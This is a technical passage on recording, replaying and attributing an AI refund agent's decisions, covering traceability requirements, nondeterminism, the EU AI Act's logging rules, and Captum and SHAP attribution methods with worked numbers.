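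| What do failed conversations have in common? | A surrogate's prediction of success | Columns that describe each run | SHAP on the surrogate, or an explainable boosting machine |

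## Recording a run so that it can be explained later

All the methods in the table above start from a record of the run. If a customer complains in March about a refund from January, the shop has only what its program stored in January. By March someone may have rewritten the note, the parcel has probably arrived, and the provider may have replaced the model.

### What to store

The shop can do fixed-text attribution with only the exact context of an action and continued access to the same model. Re-run attribution also requires a way to give the agent results from its tools.

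| Item | Which method needs it | What the shop can't answer without it |
|---|---|---|
| Exact context at each step | Fixed-text attribution, and every re-run as its starting point | Which text favoured the refund (the chat with the customer contains neither the note nor the order record) |
| Tool descriptions | The same methods, and any scoring of tools | Whether the refund tool's description invited its use for late parcels |
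| Tool results | Re-runs, and the search for the decisive step | Whether the agent misread the order record or the record was wrong |
| Memory reads and writes | Re-runs from before the agent read the note | What the note said that day, and which earlier conversation produced it |
| Model version | Every method that queries the model again | Whether today's agent is the one that issued the refund |
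| Sampling settings | Re-run attribution | How often the agent would issue this refund |
| Log-probabilities | Fixed-text attribution, and checks on a replay | Whether the refund was nearly certain or an unlucky draw, once the model is no longer available |
| Random seeds | Draw-by-draw comparison of two runs | Whether a single re-run without the note ended differently because of the note or because of chance |

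Saving the whole context at every step preserves exactly what the model read, although most of the text repeats. In the simplest design, the program can rebuild $c_4$ from $c_1$ and the steps in between. But if the program shortens or summarises old material, the rebuilt text differs from what the model read, and an attribution would explain a decision based on text the model never received.

The main sampling setting is temperature, which controls how random the choice of tokens is. At temperature 1, the program draws tokens with the model's own probabilities, and at 0.5 it squares the odds between them. Suppose the choice between a refund and a reply comes down to one token, with odds of 9 to 1 for the refund at temperature 1. At 0.5 the odds become 81 to 1, so a shop that re-ran the agent at 0.5 instead of 1 would see a reply about once in 82 runs instead of once in ten.

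### What tracing standards record

OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that sets common formats for recording what software does. Its conventions for language models cover much of what the table lists. OpenTelemetry's *Gen AI* lists fields for input messages, tool definitions, the arguments and results of tool calls, temperature and seed. It also has separate fields for the model the program requested and the model that produced the response, which matters when a general name such as "gpt-4" points to a version with a specific date.

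A trace that follows these conventions can still be useless for explaining the refund. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic Conventions for GenAI agent and framework spans*, which still had the status "Development" in April 2026, makes message histories and system instructions opt-in. By default, a trace may therefore show which model ran and how many input tokens it received, but none of the text. For retrieved documents, the recommended minimum is an identifier and a relevance score, so the shop might learn that the agent fetched note 123 but not what the note contained.

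These defaults exist because messages often contain personal data and tool definitions can be long. The list has no field for some items, including log-probabilities and the hardware that ran the model. The list of operations has no separate entry for reading or writing memory. OpenTelemetry has since moved the conventions to their own repository, so later versions may differ.

### Why temperature 0 does not guarantee the same action

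Hosted models give different answers to identical text even at temperature 0, when the program always takes the most probable token. In 2025 the AI company Thinking Machines Lab requested 1,000 completions of one prompt at temperature 0 and received 80 different texts. Mahale (2026) reports in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* that all the completions were identical for the first 102 tokens and began to diverge at the 103rd.

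The differences start with rounding. Computers store these numbers with a limited number of digits, so a sum can depend on the order of the additions. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a summary on OpenAI's forum of the company's work, gives an extreme example. $(0.1 + 10^{20}) - 10^{20}$ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, while $0.1 + (10^{20} - 10^{20})$ gives 0.1.

The same input can produce different outputs, which Thinking Machines Lab, in a passage quoted by Willison (2025), attributes to varying server load. A provider processes requests from several customers together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects how the software divides up its sums. The refund agent's action can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server at that moment. A common earlier explanation was that parallel processors add numbers in whatever order they finish, but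 the company found that language models rarely compute their outputs this way.

Most rounding differences are too small to change any token. But when two tokens are almost tied, rounding can change which one is picked, and that alters the context for everything after it. If a refund is nine times as likely as a reply, rounding won't reverse that choice. The line of reasoning at step 3 is more likely to change, because it has many tokens and a near-tie at any of them can alter the wording.

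Thinking Machines Lab also published routines that add numbers in the same order regardless of batch size. With these routines, all 1,000 completions were identical. According to Mahale, results can still change with a different graphics processor or software version, so an exact replay requires the same hardware and software. *Causal Agent Replay* reports exact replays from a local model that handled one request at a time with a fixed seed. Customers of a hosted model usually can't control these conditions, and some frontier models don't accept a temperature setting.

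### Measuring how well a replay works

Since exact replay is often out of reach, *Causal Agent Replay* reports an action-match rate, which measures how often a replay reproduces the recorded actions. One way to compute it is to give the model each recorded context $J$ times, change nothing, and count the matches:

$$m = \frac{1}{TJ}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{j=1}^{J} \mathbf{1}\bigl[\hat a_t^{(j)} = a_t\bigr]$$

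Here $\hat a_t^{(j)}$ is the action in the $j$-th replay of step $t$, and the bracket equals 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Suppose 100 replays of each step in the refund run give 100, 100, 60 and 90 matches. The rate is $350/400 = 0.875$. If the agent instead runs from start to finish and the tools return the same results, the chance of reproducing all four actions is $1 \times 1 \times 0.6 \times 0.9 = 0.54$.

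These figures depend on what counts as a match. Step 3 scores 60 if the wording has to be identical, but it might score 95 if any reasoning that favours a refund counts. An explanation that includes an action-match rate should therefore state the matching rule.

A faithful replay can have a rate below 1 when it uses fresh random draws. If the recorded log-probabilities give the refund a 0.90 chance, about 90 of 100 replays should match. Only 50 matches would suggest that something has changed, such as the model version or part of the context.

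Replays with nothing changed also show how large an effect must be to be distinguished from noise. Mahale proposes measuring this noise level first and reporting no effect smaller than it. If the refund rate differed by 3 percentage points between two sets of unchanged replays, the shop could still report that deleting the note from storage lowers the rate by 75 points, but not that removing it just before payment lowers the rate by 2. Mahale wrote the rule for an experiment that has not yet taken place, so nobody knows the noise level for a typical agent.

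### Tools with side effects

To estimate a refund rate, the shop may need to run the agent a thousand times, but it can't send a customer a thousand refunds. *Causal Agent Replay* leaves real tools with side effects out of its scope and uses simulated ones. Mahale would have every tool declare one of four classes:

- **Pure:** the tool changes nothing, as when the agent looks up an order.
- **Idempotent:** using the tool twice has the same effect as using it once, as when the agent marks an order as late.
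- **Reversible:** someone can undo the effect, as when the agent reserves an item in the warehouse.
- **Unsafe:** the effect is outside the shop's control once it happens, as with a refund or a message to a customer.

A replay must not carry out unsafe tool calls. If the shop only wants to know whether the agent would issue a refund, the replay can stop as soon as the agent calls the refund tool. If the shop also wants to know what the agent does next, the replay can give the agent the payment system's recorded confirmation.

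Recorded results are not enough when the agent makes a request in a changed run that it did not make in the original run. For instance, without the note, the agent might ask the courier's tracking service where the parcel is. The record contains no answer to that request, and each way of continuing the run can distort the result.

The simplest option is to discard such runs. Suppose the shop re-runs the agent 100 times without the note and 13 runs end in a refund. If 60 of the others call the tracking service and the shop discards them, 40 runs remain, and the refund rate appears to be 33% instead of 13%. The measured effect of the note falls from 0.75 to about 0.56 because the discarded runs are the ones in which the agent tried to answer the question. For this reason, Mahale wants the record to include every refusal to run a tool.

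If the shop queries the live tracking service in March, the service will report that the parcel has arrived, which the agent could not have learned in January. Returning an error message is no better, since the agent may offer a refund because the tracking service seems to be down. The shop could also have a language model generate a plausible tracking result, but then the refund rate would depend partly on that made-up result.

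For order lookups, the shop can avoid the problem by using a dated copy of its own database, which can handle lookups that the original run never made. For outside services such as the courier's, it will probably need a simulation. The shop can then try several plausible responses and check whether its conclusion about the note holds for all of them.

### Mahale's traceability specification

Mahale turns these needs into twelve requirements. The first four make it possible to reconstruct a run, the next five to replay it with one step changed, and the last three to defend an attribution if someone disputes it.

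| Requirement | What the record must include | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| R1 | An identifier for the run, a number for each step, and the earlier step whose output it used | Putting the steps in order |
| R2 | The type of each step: model call, tool call, retrieval, memory read, memory write or branch | Choosing a change that makes sense for that step |
| R3 | The inputs and outputs of every step, or a cryptographic fingerprint of them with the content still retrievable | Having something to replace, and detecting later edits |
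| R4 | The rule that scores the outcome, with its version and without any call to a model | Keeping a model judge's variability out of the scores |
| R5 | A key for each random draw that depends only on the run, the step and the replay number | Giving the original and the changed run the same random draws |
| R6 | The probabilities from which the model drew its tokens, or a sufficient summary | Keeping the two runs in agreement more often |
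| R7 | The model version, numerical precision, software versions, processor, and whether batching affects the output | Separating the agent's variability from the server's |
| R8 | The side-effect class of each tool | Refusing unsafe calls during a replay |
| R9 | The outside data that each tool read, and when | Replaying under the original conditions |
| R10 | The full record, for as long as the system's technical documentation | Having evidence when a dispute arises |
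| R11 | One party responsible for the whole run, or a shared key that joins the parts held by different companies | Reassembling a run that crosses company boundaries |
| R12 | Effects with their plus or minus signs, and how often any ratio of effects was undefined | Exposing ratios that hide opposing effects |

R5 rules out the common practice of drawing random numbers in sequence from a generator, because if a changed run makes one extra tool call, all the later steps receive different numbers. With R5, step 4 gets the same number in both runs, whatever happened before it. This takes no extra work at the design stage, but nobody can add it to a run afterwards.

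R6 needs the most storage of the requirements, because the model gives a probability to every token in its vocabulary at every draw. Mahale tested it on pairs of artificial distributions over 32 tokens. At one moderate difference between the distributions, the two runs agreed on 82% of draws with stored probabilities, compared with 41% with shared random numbers alone. Mahale has not tested this on a language model.

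R4 may be the hardest for the shop to meet. A simple rule can detect a refund, but judging whether a reply told the customer where the parcel was usually takes a person or a model. The shop could check whether the reply quotes the tracking status, but that check might fail good replies that word it differently.

No company has yet tried to follow the specification, and the cost estimates come from reasoning, not measurement. R9 covers only data that a tool read, so it would not supply the missing answer from the courier.

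### What the EU AI Act requires

Mahale wrote the specification with the European Union's AI Act in mind. Annex III of the Act lists high-risk uses, including assessing people's creditworthiness. The shop's refund agent probably doesn't fall under any of these uses, but an agent that decided on the bank's loans would.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically over their lifetime. The logs must help to identify risks and monitor the system in use. The article sets minimum log contents only for remote biometric identification, including the times of each use and the people who verified the result. It doesn't mention recording contexts, tool results or model versions for a loan agent.

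The European Commission's *Article 86* sets out a right to an explanation when an organisation bases a decision on the output of an Annex III system (critical infrastructure is exempt) and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. A person who believes the decision adversely affects their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask that organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. A rejected borrower would therefore ask the bank, even if another company built the agent. As Mahale reads Article 86, it does not require the bank to show which part of the agent caused the rejection.

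The two articles have different starting dates. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act and postponed the logging duty for Annex III systems from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. High-risk systems in regulated products have until 2 August 2028. Article 86 is outside the postponed sections, so it has applied since the general starting date, which remained 2 August 2026. The official texts confirm both dates that Mahale gives. For about sixteen months, people can have a right to an explanation while the Act does not yet require the logs that could support one.

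The right may be narrower in practice than those dates suggest, because the amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems that were on the market before the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that. Read literally, this exemption could also exclude most loan agents now in use from Article 86, which Mahale does not discuss. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. In August, after the amendment had taken effect, the European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* still gave 2 August 2026 as the cut-off for existing systems.

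Once the logging duty applies, companies will have to keep logs for at least six months and technical documentation for ten years, according to Mahale. A borrower who questions a decision after eight months might find that the bank still has a description of its agent but no record of the run. Under R10, the bank would keep the record for ten years too. But the record may contain the borrower's personal data, and Mahale leaves open whether data protection law would allow the bank to keep it that long.

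## Explaining a single action with Captum and SHAP

The shop has the exact context $c_4$ and a copy of the model, and wants to know which text in that context favoured the refund over a reply. Both Captum and SHAP can show this using fixed-text attribution, although this method understates causes that worked through the agent's earlier reasoning, such as the note. The user has to choose how to divide the context, what to replace hidden parts with and which text to score, and each choice can change the result.

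### Captum's procedure for language models

Most of Captum's methods expect numbers as input and explain the output by changing those numbers. That makes little sense for text, because a token's number is only its position in the model's vocabulary. Since version 0.7, Captum has had an input class that turns a text into parts that are either present or absent, and a wrapper, LLMAttribution, that connects this input to the older methods. The procedure has four steps:

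1. Choose a perturbation method and wrap it in LLMAttribution. The options are feature ablation, exact Shapley values, Shapley Value Sampling, LIME and Kernel SHAP.
2. Define the parts. TextTokenInput makes every token a part, and TextTemplateInput uses segments that the user marks out.
3. Fix the target, the text whose probability the scores will explain.
4. Choose the scale, either log-probability (the default) or probability.

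For the refund, the code could look like this:

```python
from captum.attr import LLMAttribution, ShapleyValues, TextTemplateInput

parts = {
    "instructions": shop_instructions,
    "question": customer_question,
    "note": note_call_and_result,
    "order": order_call_and_result,
    "reasoning": reasoning_line,
}
inp = TextTemplateInput(template=build_context, values=parts)
explainer = LLMAttribution(ShapleyValues(model), tokenizer)
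result = explainer.attribute(inp, target="issue_refund")
```

The shop has to write `build_context` itself. This function takes the five parts, with an empty string for any hidden part, and returns the context up to where the tool's name begins. The tool descriptions stay fixed. A template can also be a string with placeholders in curly brackets, but tool descriptions often contain curly brackets, which Python would treat as placeholders too.

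It is important to supply the target. Without one, Captum has the model generate up to 25 tokens, always taking the most probable, and explains that text, which could be a reply the agent never sent or half of a refund call. If the record includes the token numbers of the original call, the shop can pass those instead of a string, so that the text can't be split into different tokens.

Captum gives each part of the input one score for the whole target and usually a separate score for each target token. According to Captum's *LLM Attribution Classes*, LIME and Kernel SHAP give only the whole-target scores. Finding out what favoured the tool's name with either method therefore requires making the name the entire target.

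By default, Captum runs the model once for each target token, as in normal generation. Setting `forward_in_tokens=False` scores the whole target in a single pass, which is faster but may give slightly different probabilities.

A second wrapper, LLMGradientAttribution, uses gradients. A token's number cannot change gradually, so Captum takes the gradient with respect to the list of numbers that represents the token in the model, then adds up the results to get one score per token. Captum's source code accepts three methods: layer integrated gradients, layer gradient SHAP (which averages gradients at random points between a baseline and the input) and layer gradient × activation (which multiplies each internal value by its gradient). Version 0.8.0 added the last two, according to Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of captum*, although Captum's tutorial still describes layer integrated gradients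 as the only option. All three work only with TextTokenInput and log-probabilities.

### Tokens or segments

Tokens require no decisions from the user, but a single token often means little. In Captum's tutorial, Llama 2 continues the prompt "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The tokenizer may split "Palm" into the tokens "_Pal" and "m", and a score for "m" is not informative. Miglani and colleagues point out that changing "Palm" on its own also produces the name of a city that does not exist in Florida, and the model may react to the odd name in unexpected ways.

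Token scores can also miss an important passage. Suppose the stored note says that customers with late parcels were happy to get refunds. Deleting any one word leaves the message clear, so leave-one-out could give every word a score near zero even if deleting the whole note would change the action.

The gradient method has to score tokens, and the scores can be hard to interpret. When the tutorial applies layer integrated gradients to the prompt about Dave, the most important token is "lives", and it is hard to see how that word relates to his hobbies.

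Segments can also be too large. The shop's instructions might contain one rule that favours refunds, with a score of +1.0, and another that discourages them, with a score of −0.9. If both rules were in one segment, it could score about +0.1, and the shop might conclude that its instructions hardly mattered. A sensible start is one segment for each message, tool result and line of reasoning. The shop can then split any segment that scores highly or that it suspects contains opposing rules.

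Some agents read screenshots instead of text. Captum's ImageMaskInput divides an image into regions and by default paints hidden regions white. A Captum tutorial that uses Gemma 4 to describe a photo of a car compares a grid of 20 cells with 14 regions found by a segmentation model. The grid is quicker to make, but its cells cut across objects. On a screenshot, a cell might contain half of the "Refund" button and half of the one next to it.

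### Parts that belong together

Some segments make sense only together. If "Seattle" replaces "Palm Coast" while "FL" stays, the prompt puts Seattle in Florida. The tutorial therefore uses the `mask` setting to group city with state and name with pronoun. Captum then hides or shows all members of a group together. It also prints the group's score once for each member, so adding up the printed scores counts the group twice.

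A tool call and its result should be treated as one part of the agent's context. If the shop hides the note but leaves the call, the agent appears to have asked for a note and received nothing. The model may then be more likely to fetch the note again, which would lower the probability of a refund regardless of the note's content. The code above therefore groups the call and the result as `note_call_and_result`.

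Repeated facts need grouping too. The order record shows that the parcel is late, and the agent repeated this in its reasoning. To test the effect of that fact, the shop would have to group the record with the sentence that repeats the fact.

### What to put in place of a hidden part

By default, TextTemplateInput deletes a hidden segment, while TextTokenInput replaces a hidden token with token number 0. Captum's source code describes 0 as the usual number for an "unknown" token, but this varies by model. In GPT-2's vocabulary, token 0 is "!", so the default would test the effect of replacing each hidden token with an exclamation mark.

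Deleting words can leave text that the model would rarely encounter. Without "Dave", the tutorial's prompt starts with "lives in Palm Coast" and has no subject. The tutorial then uses replacements that fit the sentence: Sarah for Dave, Seattle for Palm Coast, WA for FL, doctor for lawyer and Her for His. Each score then measures the effect of the original text relative to its replacement. Palm Coast makes golf more likely and hiking less likely than Seattle does, which may reflect Seattle's mountains as much as anything about Palm Coast.

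For an agent, deletion and replacement can answer quite different questions. Suppose that deleting the order record lowers the probability of the refund tool from 0.90 to 0.80, while replacing it with a record of a parcel that arrived on time lowers it to 0.10. In log-probability, the order record scores

$$\ln\frac{0.90}{0.80} = 0.12 \qquad\text{or}\qquad \ln\frac{0.90}{0.10} = 2.20$$

The first score measures how much the refund depended on having a record at all, and the second measures how much it depended on the parcel being late. In the second test, the record contradicts the agent's reasoning, where the parcel is still late, so the shop might want to change the record and the reasoning together.

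A single replacement may be unusual, so Captum can also draw replacements from lists. The tutorial's lists contain four pairs of names and pronouns, two pairs of cities and states, and five occupations, which makes 40 combinations. Pairing Seattle with WA in the list prevents "Seattle, MA", and the mask prevents "Seattle, FL". Captum draws a new combination for each altered prompt and averages the scores over several trials. The tutorial uses only three trials for 40 combinations, so a second run could give noticeably different scores.

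The shop could replace its note with notes from other conversations. If they are a fair sample, the score shows how this note differed from a typical one. But if half also praise refunds and half warn against them, the average describes neither group, and the shop should report the two separately.

### Choosing the text to score

Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* describes a language model as a classifier that chooses the next token from its vocabulary, which has about 200,000 entries in GPT-5. A single token often determines which tool an agent calls. The rest of the call is usually much longer, and a score for the whole call can lead to a very different conclusion from a score for the tool's name.

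Suppose the refund call consists of a one-token tool name and an eight-token payment reference that appears only in the order record. The model gives each token of the reference a probability of 0.99 when the record is present and 0.05 when it is absent. The table shows how far the log-probability falls when one part is deleted. The numbers are illustrative, and those for the note and the reasoning follow from the refund probabilities used earlier.

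| Deleted part | Tool's name | Payment reference | Whole call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Note | 0.02 | 0 | 0.02 |
| Reasoning | 0.41 | 0 | 0.41 |
| Order record | 0.12 | 23.89 | 24.00 |

The order record looks about 60 times as important as the reasoning when explaining the whole call, but the reasoning matters more than three times as much as the record when explaining only the tool's name.

A long argument can dominate the score even when each of its tokens changes very little. If the call includes a 60-token message to the customer, and deleting one part of the input lowers the log-probability of each token by 0.05, the message adds 3.0 to that part's score. Dividing by the number of tokens doesn't solve this, because the one-token tool name then makes up only 1/61 of the average.

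A total can also hide effects that cancel out. Miglani and colleagues used Shapley Value Sampling to score the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking". The city name "Palm Coast" scored +1.08 for golf, −0.88 for hiking and −0.27 for cooking. The golf score corresponds to nearly tripling the probability, but the three scores add up to −0.07, which on its own would suggest that the city made almost no difference.

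The best target for explaining the choice of tool is usually the first token at which the possible calls differ. With tools named `send_refund` and `send_reply`, both names may begin with the token "send", so the choice comes after it. If the question is about the call's contents, such as why the agent refunded £60 instead of £16, the whole call is a better target, and the shop should look at the scores for the amount.

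The third option is the difference in log-probability between two actions. Suppose deleting the tool descriptions makes the model often write calls in the wrong format, which halves the probability of both a refund (from 0.90 to 0.45) and a reply (from 0.10 to 0.05). The descriptions then score 0.69 for the refund's log-probability but zero for the difference between refund and reply.

LLMAttribution can't score a difference directly, but the shop can run it twice, once with each action as the target, and subtract the scores. This works for leave-one-out and Shapley values because both methods are linear in the score being explained. With Shapley Value Sampling, both runs should use the same random orders, or the difference will contain noise from both runs. Each target should also end at the tool name, because a reply may run to a hundred tokens and comparing complete texts would bring back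 the problem of length.

The scale matters too. Here are the Shapley values for the note and the reasoning, calculated from the same four refund probabilities as before (0.05 with neither, 0.60 with the note, 0.88 with the reasoning and 0.90 with both):

| Scale | Note | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 0.285 | 0.565 |
| Log-probability | 1.25 | 1.64 |
| Log-odds | 1.78 | 3.36 |

Log-odds are the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$. If a refund and a reply are the only possible actions, they equal the difference between the two actions' log-probabilities. The note gets about half as much credit as the reasoning in probability and in log-odds, but about three quarters as much in log-probability. Log-probability depends on ratios, so the twelvefold rise from 0.05 to 0.60 carries a lot of weight. Managers will probably find probability the easiest scale to understand, while log-probability allows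 a call's score to be split among its tokens.

### What SHAP offers for text

SHAP needs less preparation than Captum. Given a model and its tokenizer, it chooses how to divide the input into parts, how to hide those parts and which algorithm to use. In SHAP's *Text to Text Explanation*, one line of code sets up an explanation of a model that summarises news articles.

The algorithm is the partition explainer, which arranges the tokens in a tree where neighbouring tokens form small groups and small groups form larger ones. At the top of the tree the text has two parts, and four coalitions (neither part, each part alone and both) are enough to calculate their Shapley values. The explainer then splits each part, divides its credit between the pieces and continues down the tree. A group therefore always gets the credit it would have received as a single feature. SHAP's documentation calls the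 results Owen values, after a version of Shapley values for players in groups, but a contributor on GitHub argues that they are Winter values, the version for groups within groups.

With a balanced tree, the number of model runs grows with the square of the number of tokens, instead of doubling with each token. For 12,000 tokens, that square is 144 million, so the user has to limit the number of runs on a long context. When the explainer reaches the limit, it assigns the remaining credit to whole groups of tokens, as SHAP's *Partition explainer* describes. This often suits text, where a score for a phrase is more useful than a score for each word.

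The groups sometimes split a single unit of meaning. The article in SHAP's example mentions a contribution of £1.3m, and the explainer put "£1." in one group and "3m" in the next. In an agent's context, it could split an order number or a tool call in the same way.

SHAP scores each output token by its log-odds, which change sharply when the token's probability is close to 1. If the probability rises from 0.99 to 0.999, the log-odds rise by 2.31 while the log-probability rises by only 0.01. The log-odds of single tokens also don't add up to the log-odds of the whole text, so their total over the refund call would have no clear meaning.

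Two other SHAP examples come close to what an agent needs. *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* scores an output that the user chooses. With "They love their vodka!" as the output, it measures which nationality in the input makes "vodka" most likely. The shop could supply the refund call as the chosen output. *Text to Multiclass Explanation* treats GPT-2's most probable next words as separate classes and explains each one. When the agent is about to name a tool, those words should include the names of the main candidate tools.

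SHAP's text classes have no equivalent of Captum's templates, which give each segment its own replacement, but users can write their own hiding function and tree. A simpler way is to give SHAP a function that takes five inputs, each zero or one, builds the matching context and returns the log-probability of the refund tool. SHAP then treats the agent's context as a table with five columns, and its exact explainer can calculate the Shapley values. This requires the shop to write most of what Captum already provides, so Captum is usually easier to use for an agent that runs on an open model.

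### The cost for a 12,000-token context

An agent's context can reach 12,000 tokens after a few tool calls. Leave-one-out by token needs one run with the full context and one with each token removed, or 12,001 runs. The model reads about 12,000 tokens in each run, or about 144 million in total. Exact Shapley values for five segments need $2^5 = 32$ runs and at most 384,000 tokens. Table entries are for a one-token target unless marked otherwise.

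| Method | Model runs | Tokens read (at most) |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out, every token | 12,001 | 144 million |
| Leave-one-out, 5 segments | 6 | 72,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, 5 segments | 32 | 384,000 |
| Exact Shapley values, 20 segments | 1,048,576 | 12.6 billion |
| Sampled Shapley values, 20 segments, 25 orders | 501 | 6 million |
| Integrated gradients, 50 points | 50, each with a gradient | 600,000 |
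| Integrated gradients, 50 points, 40-token target | 2,000, each with a gradient | 24 million |

At a hypothetical price of $1 per million tokens, leave-one-out by token costs $144, while exact Shapley values for five segments cost 38 cents. Unlike leave-one-out, Shapley values also account for combinations. With 20 segments, exact calculation is infeasible, so the shop has to sample combinations instead.

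Some of this computation can be avoided. A server that reuses its computation on shared openings would roughly halve the 144 million, because two contexts that differ only at token 6,000 have the same first half. When Captum scores a target token by token, it caches its computation on the context, so each further target token adds little. If the model doesn't support this caching, a 40-token call takes 40 full passes for every coalition.

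Captum's exact Shapley method can take more runs than the table suggests because it works through every order of the parts. Five parts have 120 orders, which means about 600 runs if the program recalculates a coalition each time it comes up. Saving the result for each coalition brings this back to 32.

The table also leaves out memory, which is often the real limit for gradients. Captum's *Algorithm Comparison Matrix* shows that the memory for integrated gradients grows with the number of points multiplied by the size of the input. If a model represents each token by 4,096 numbers of two bytes each, then 50 copies of a 12,000-token context take up

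$$50 \times 12{,}000 \times 4{,}096 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 4.9 \text{ GB}$$

Besides the input, the computer must keep intermediate results from every layer of the model to calculate a gradient. Processing a few points at a time gives the same scores with less memory, but on a long context even one point may need more memory than a single graphics processor has. Perturbation methods don't need to keep these intermediate results. For contexts that are too long or have too many parts for any of these methods, approximations such as ContextCite need less computation.

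### When the model is behind an API

Gradients require the model's weights, so they are unavailable for a hosted model. Log-probabilities may be unavailable too. According to Mindful Modeler, GPT-5 and Claude return none, and GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the most probable tokens.

A short list of log-probabilities may be enough to score the choice of tool, as long as both tool names are on it. If the refund tool drops off the list when a part is hidden, the shop knows only that the tool's probability is below the lowest one shown. If the provider reports log-probabilities only for text that the model has just written, the shop can't score the recorded call as a whole.

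If log-probabilities are unavailable, the simplest substitute is to record 1 if the agent still chooses a refund and 0 if it doesn't. In the example with the note and the reasoning, a refund is the most probable action whenever at least one of the two is present. The four values therefore become 0, 1, 1 and 1, and the Shapley values are 0.5 each. These scores no longer show that the reasoning mattered about twice as much as the note.

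Repeated sampling gives a finer measure. The shop runs the model on each altered context many times and counts the refunds. This has an advantage over log-probabilities, because the count includes every way of writing the refund call and not only the recorded one. The drawback is the number of runs. To separate a rate of 0.90 from one of 0.88 by two standard errors, the number of runs $K$ for each context has to satisfy

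$$2\sqrt{\frac{0.90 \times 0.10 + 0.88 \times 0.12}{K}} \le 0.02$$

which gives nearly 2,000 runs per context, or about 47 million tokens for the two contexts. With log-probabilities, two runs and 24,000 tokens would do. Large effects are much cheaper to detect. About 15 runs per context are enough to tell 0.90 from 0.60, so sampling is practical if the shop only wants to find the parts that made a big difference.

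Another substitute is to compare texts using a second model, which lets SHAP explain a function that returns only text. The function produces a new output from each altered input, and the second model calculates the log-odds of the original output given the new one. The log-odds should be high if the two outputs are similar.

SHAP's news example shows how much this can change an explanation by explaining the same summary of the rugby article both ways. The summary's first word is "New", from "New Welsh Rugby Union chairman". With the model's own log-odds, the highest-scoring passage for that word is about the chairman succeeding a deposed predecessor after elections (+1.06), which makes sense. With the text comparison, which is an approximation, the highest-scoring passage is a 43-token one about players who joined a French club (+0.33). That passage had scored only about +0.01 with the model's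 own log-odds. This comparison covers only one word in one summary.

TokenSHAP also works from text alone. It hides parts of the prompt, collects the model's new responses and uses their similarity to the original response as the value of each coalition. Text similarity is a reasonable measure for an essay or an answer to a question, but it is riskier for actions, where a small change in wording can have a large effect. "Issue a refund for order 4471" and "Decline a refund for order 4471" share five of their six words, so a measure based on shared words would rate them as 83% similar. "Send the customer their money back" shares no words with the first sentence but means almost the same. A measure based on meaning would handle that paraphrase better, though it could still give a high score to two refunds for different orders. Because an agent's tool calls have a fixed format, the shop can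 avoid the problem by comparing only the tool's name and the order number in each response.

The shop could also run an open model on the recorded context and explain that model's choice with Captum. This costs little and gives exact log-probabilities, but the explanation applies only to the open model. Even if both models choose a refund, one may do so because of the note and the other because of the order record.

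## Finding the influential parts of a long history

The refund agent's context had five segments, few enough to compute exact Shapley values. An agent that has worked for an hour may have read a hundred messages, tool results and notes containing thousands of sentences. Most of that text usually has little to do with any one action, so finding the few influential pieces first and examining only those closely saves a lot of computation.

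Qian, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in two stages in *The Why Behind the Action*. They first score whole pieces of the history, then score the sentences inside the highest-scoring pieces. In their opening example, which is very close to the shop's refund, a customer asks about a delayed delivery and the agent issues a refund because its memory links refunds with high ratings.

### Replaying the history piece by piece

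A piece is one observation or one action, such as a user's message, a tool result or a line of reasoning. The first stage shows the model a growing part of the history $h_1, h_2, \ldots$ and records, each time, the log-probability of the action that the agent eventually took. The increase that comes with each new piece is its temporal gain:

$$\psi_i = \log p(a_T \mid h_1, \ldots, h_i), \qquad g_i = \psi_i - \psi_{i-1}$$

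The table applies this to the note and the reasoning, using the same refund probabilities as before (0.05 with neither, 0.60 with only the note, 0.88 with only the reasoning, and 0.90 with both).

| Order of appearance | Note gains | Reasoning gains |
|---|---|---|
| Note, then reasoning | 2.48 | 0.41 |
| Reasoning, then note | 0.02 | 2.87 |
| Average (the Shapley values) | 1.25 | 1.64 |

The agent read the note before it wrote the reasoning, so the first row shows the temporal gains, which make the note look six times as important as the reasoning. Leave-one-out gives the note only 0.02 because it scores each part as if it had arrived last.

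Temporal gains take little computation. A history with 20 pieces needs 20 queries, but a program that keeps its earlier computation reads the history only once and the action once per piece.

They also have two weaknesses, the first of which is timing. After reading the note, the agent was most likely to look up the order next, so an immediate refund would have been improbable whatever the note contained. Part of the order record's gain may reflect only that the lookup was already done.

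The other weakness is that temporal gain is still a fixed-text method. When the replay stops after the note, the model has to choose an action at once, without first writing its line of reasoning. The note's gain in probability is 0.55, compared with 0.752 from re-running the agent.

### One order out of many

Ordinary Shapley values give every order equal weight. Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019), in *Asymmetric Shapley values*, introduced the variant mentioned earlier, which lets the user decide how much each order $\pi$ counts:

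$$\phi_i^{(w)} = \sum_{\pi} w(\pi)\,\bigl[v(\text{parts up to and including } i \text{ in } \pi) - v(\text{parts before } i \text{ in } \pi)\bigr]$$

The weights $w(\pi)$ sum to 1, and the resulting values satisfy all the usual Shapley axioms except symmetry. Temporal gains are the extreme case, in which the order in which the events happened has weight 1 and all other orders have weight 0.

A good reason for choosing that order is that the note came before the reasoning and could influence it. The reverse order also relies on a context that the agent would seldom have produced, with the reasoning but not the note.

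The opposite weighting is also useful. To test a college's admissions for discrimination, Frye and colleagues put the applicant's choice of department before gender, so that gender's score measures what gender adds once the department is known. For the refund, the equivalent score is the note's 0.02, which is the effect of the filter the engineer proposed.

When several parts carry the same information, using a single order gives nearly all the credit to the earliest one. Frye and colleagues trained a network to detect epileptic seizures in one-second recordings of brain activity, each with 178 time points. When the points were taken in time order, the scores fell about a hundredfold after the first 25. Yet each recording was an arbitrary second of a longer episode, so its opening was no more informative than the rest. Similarly, if an agent reads in three places that a parcel is late, the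 first gets most of the credit even if the agent would have acted the same without it.

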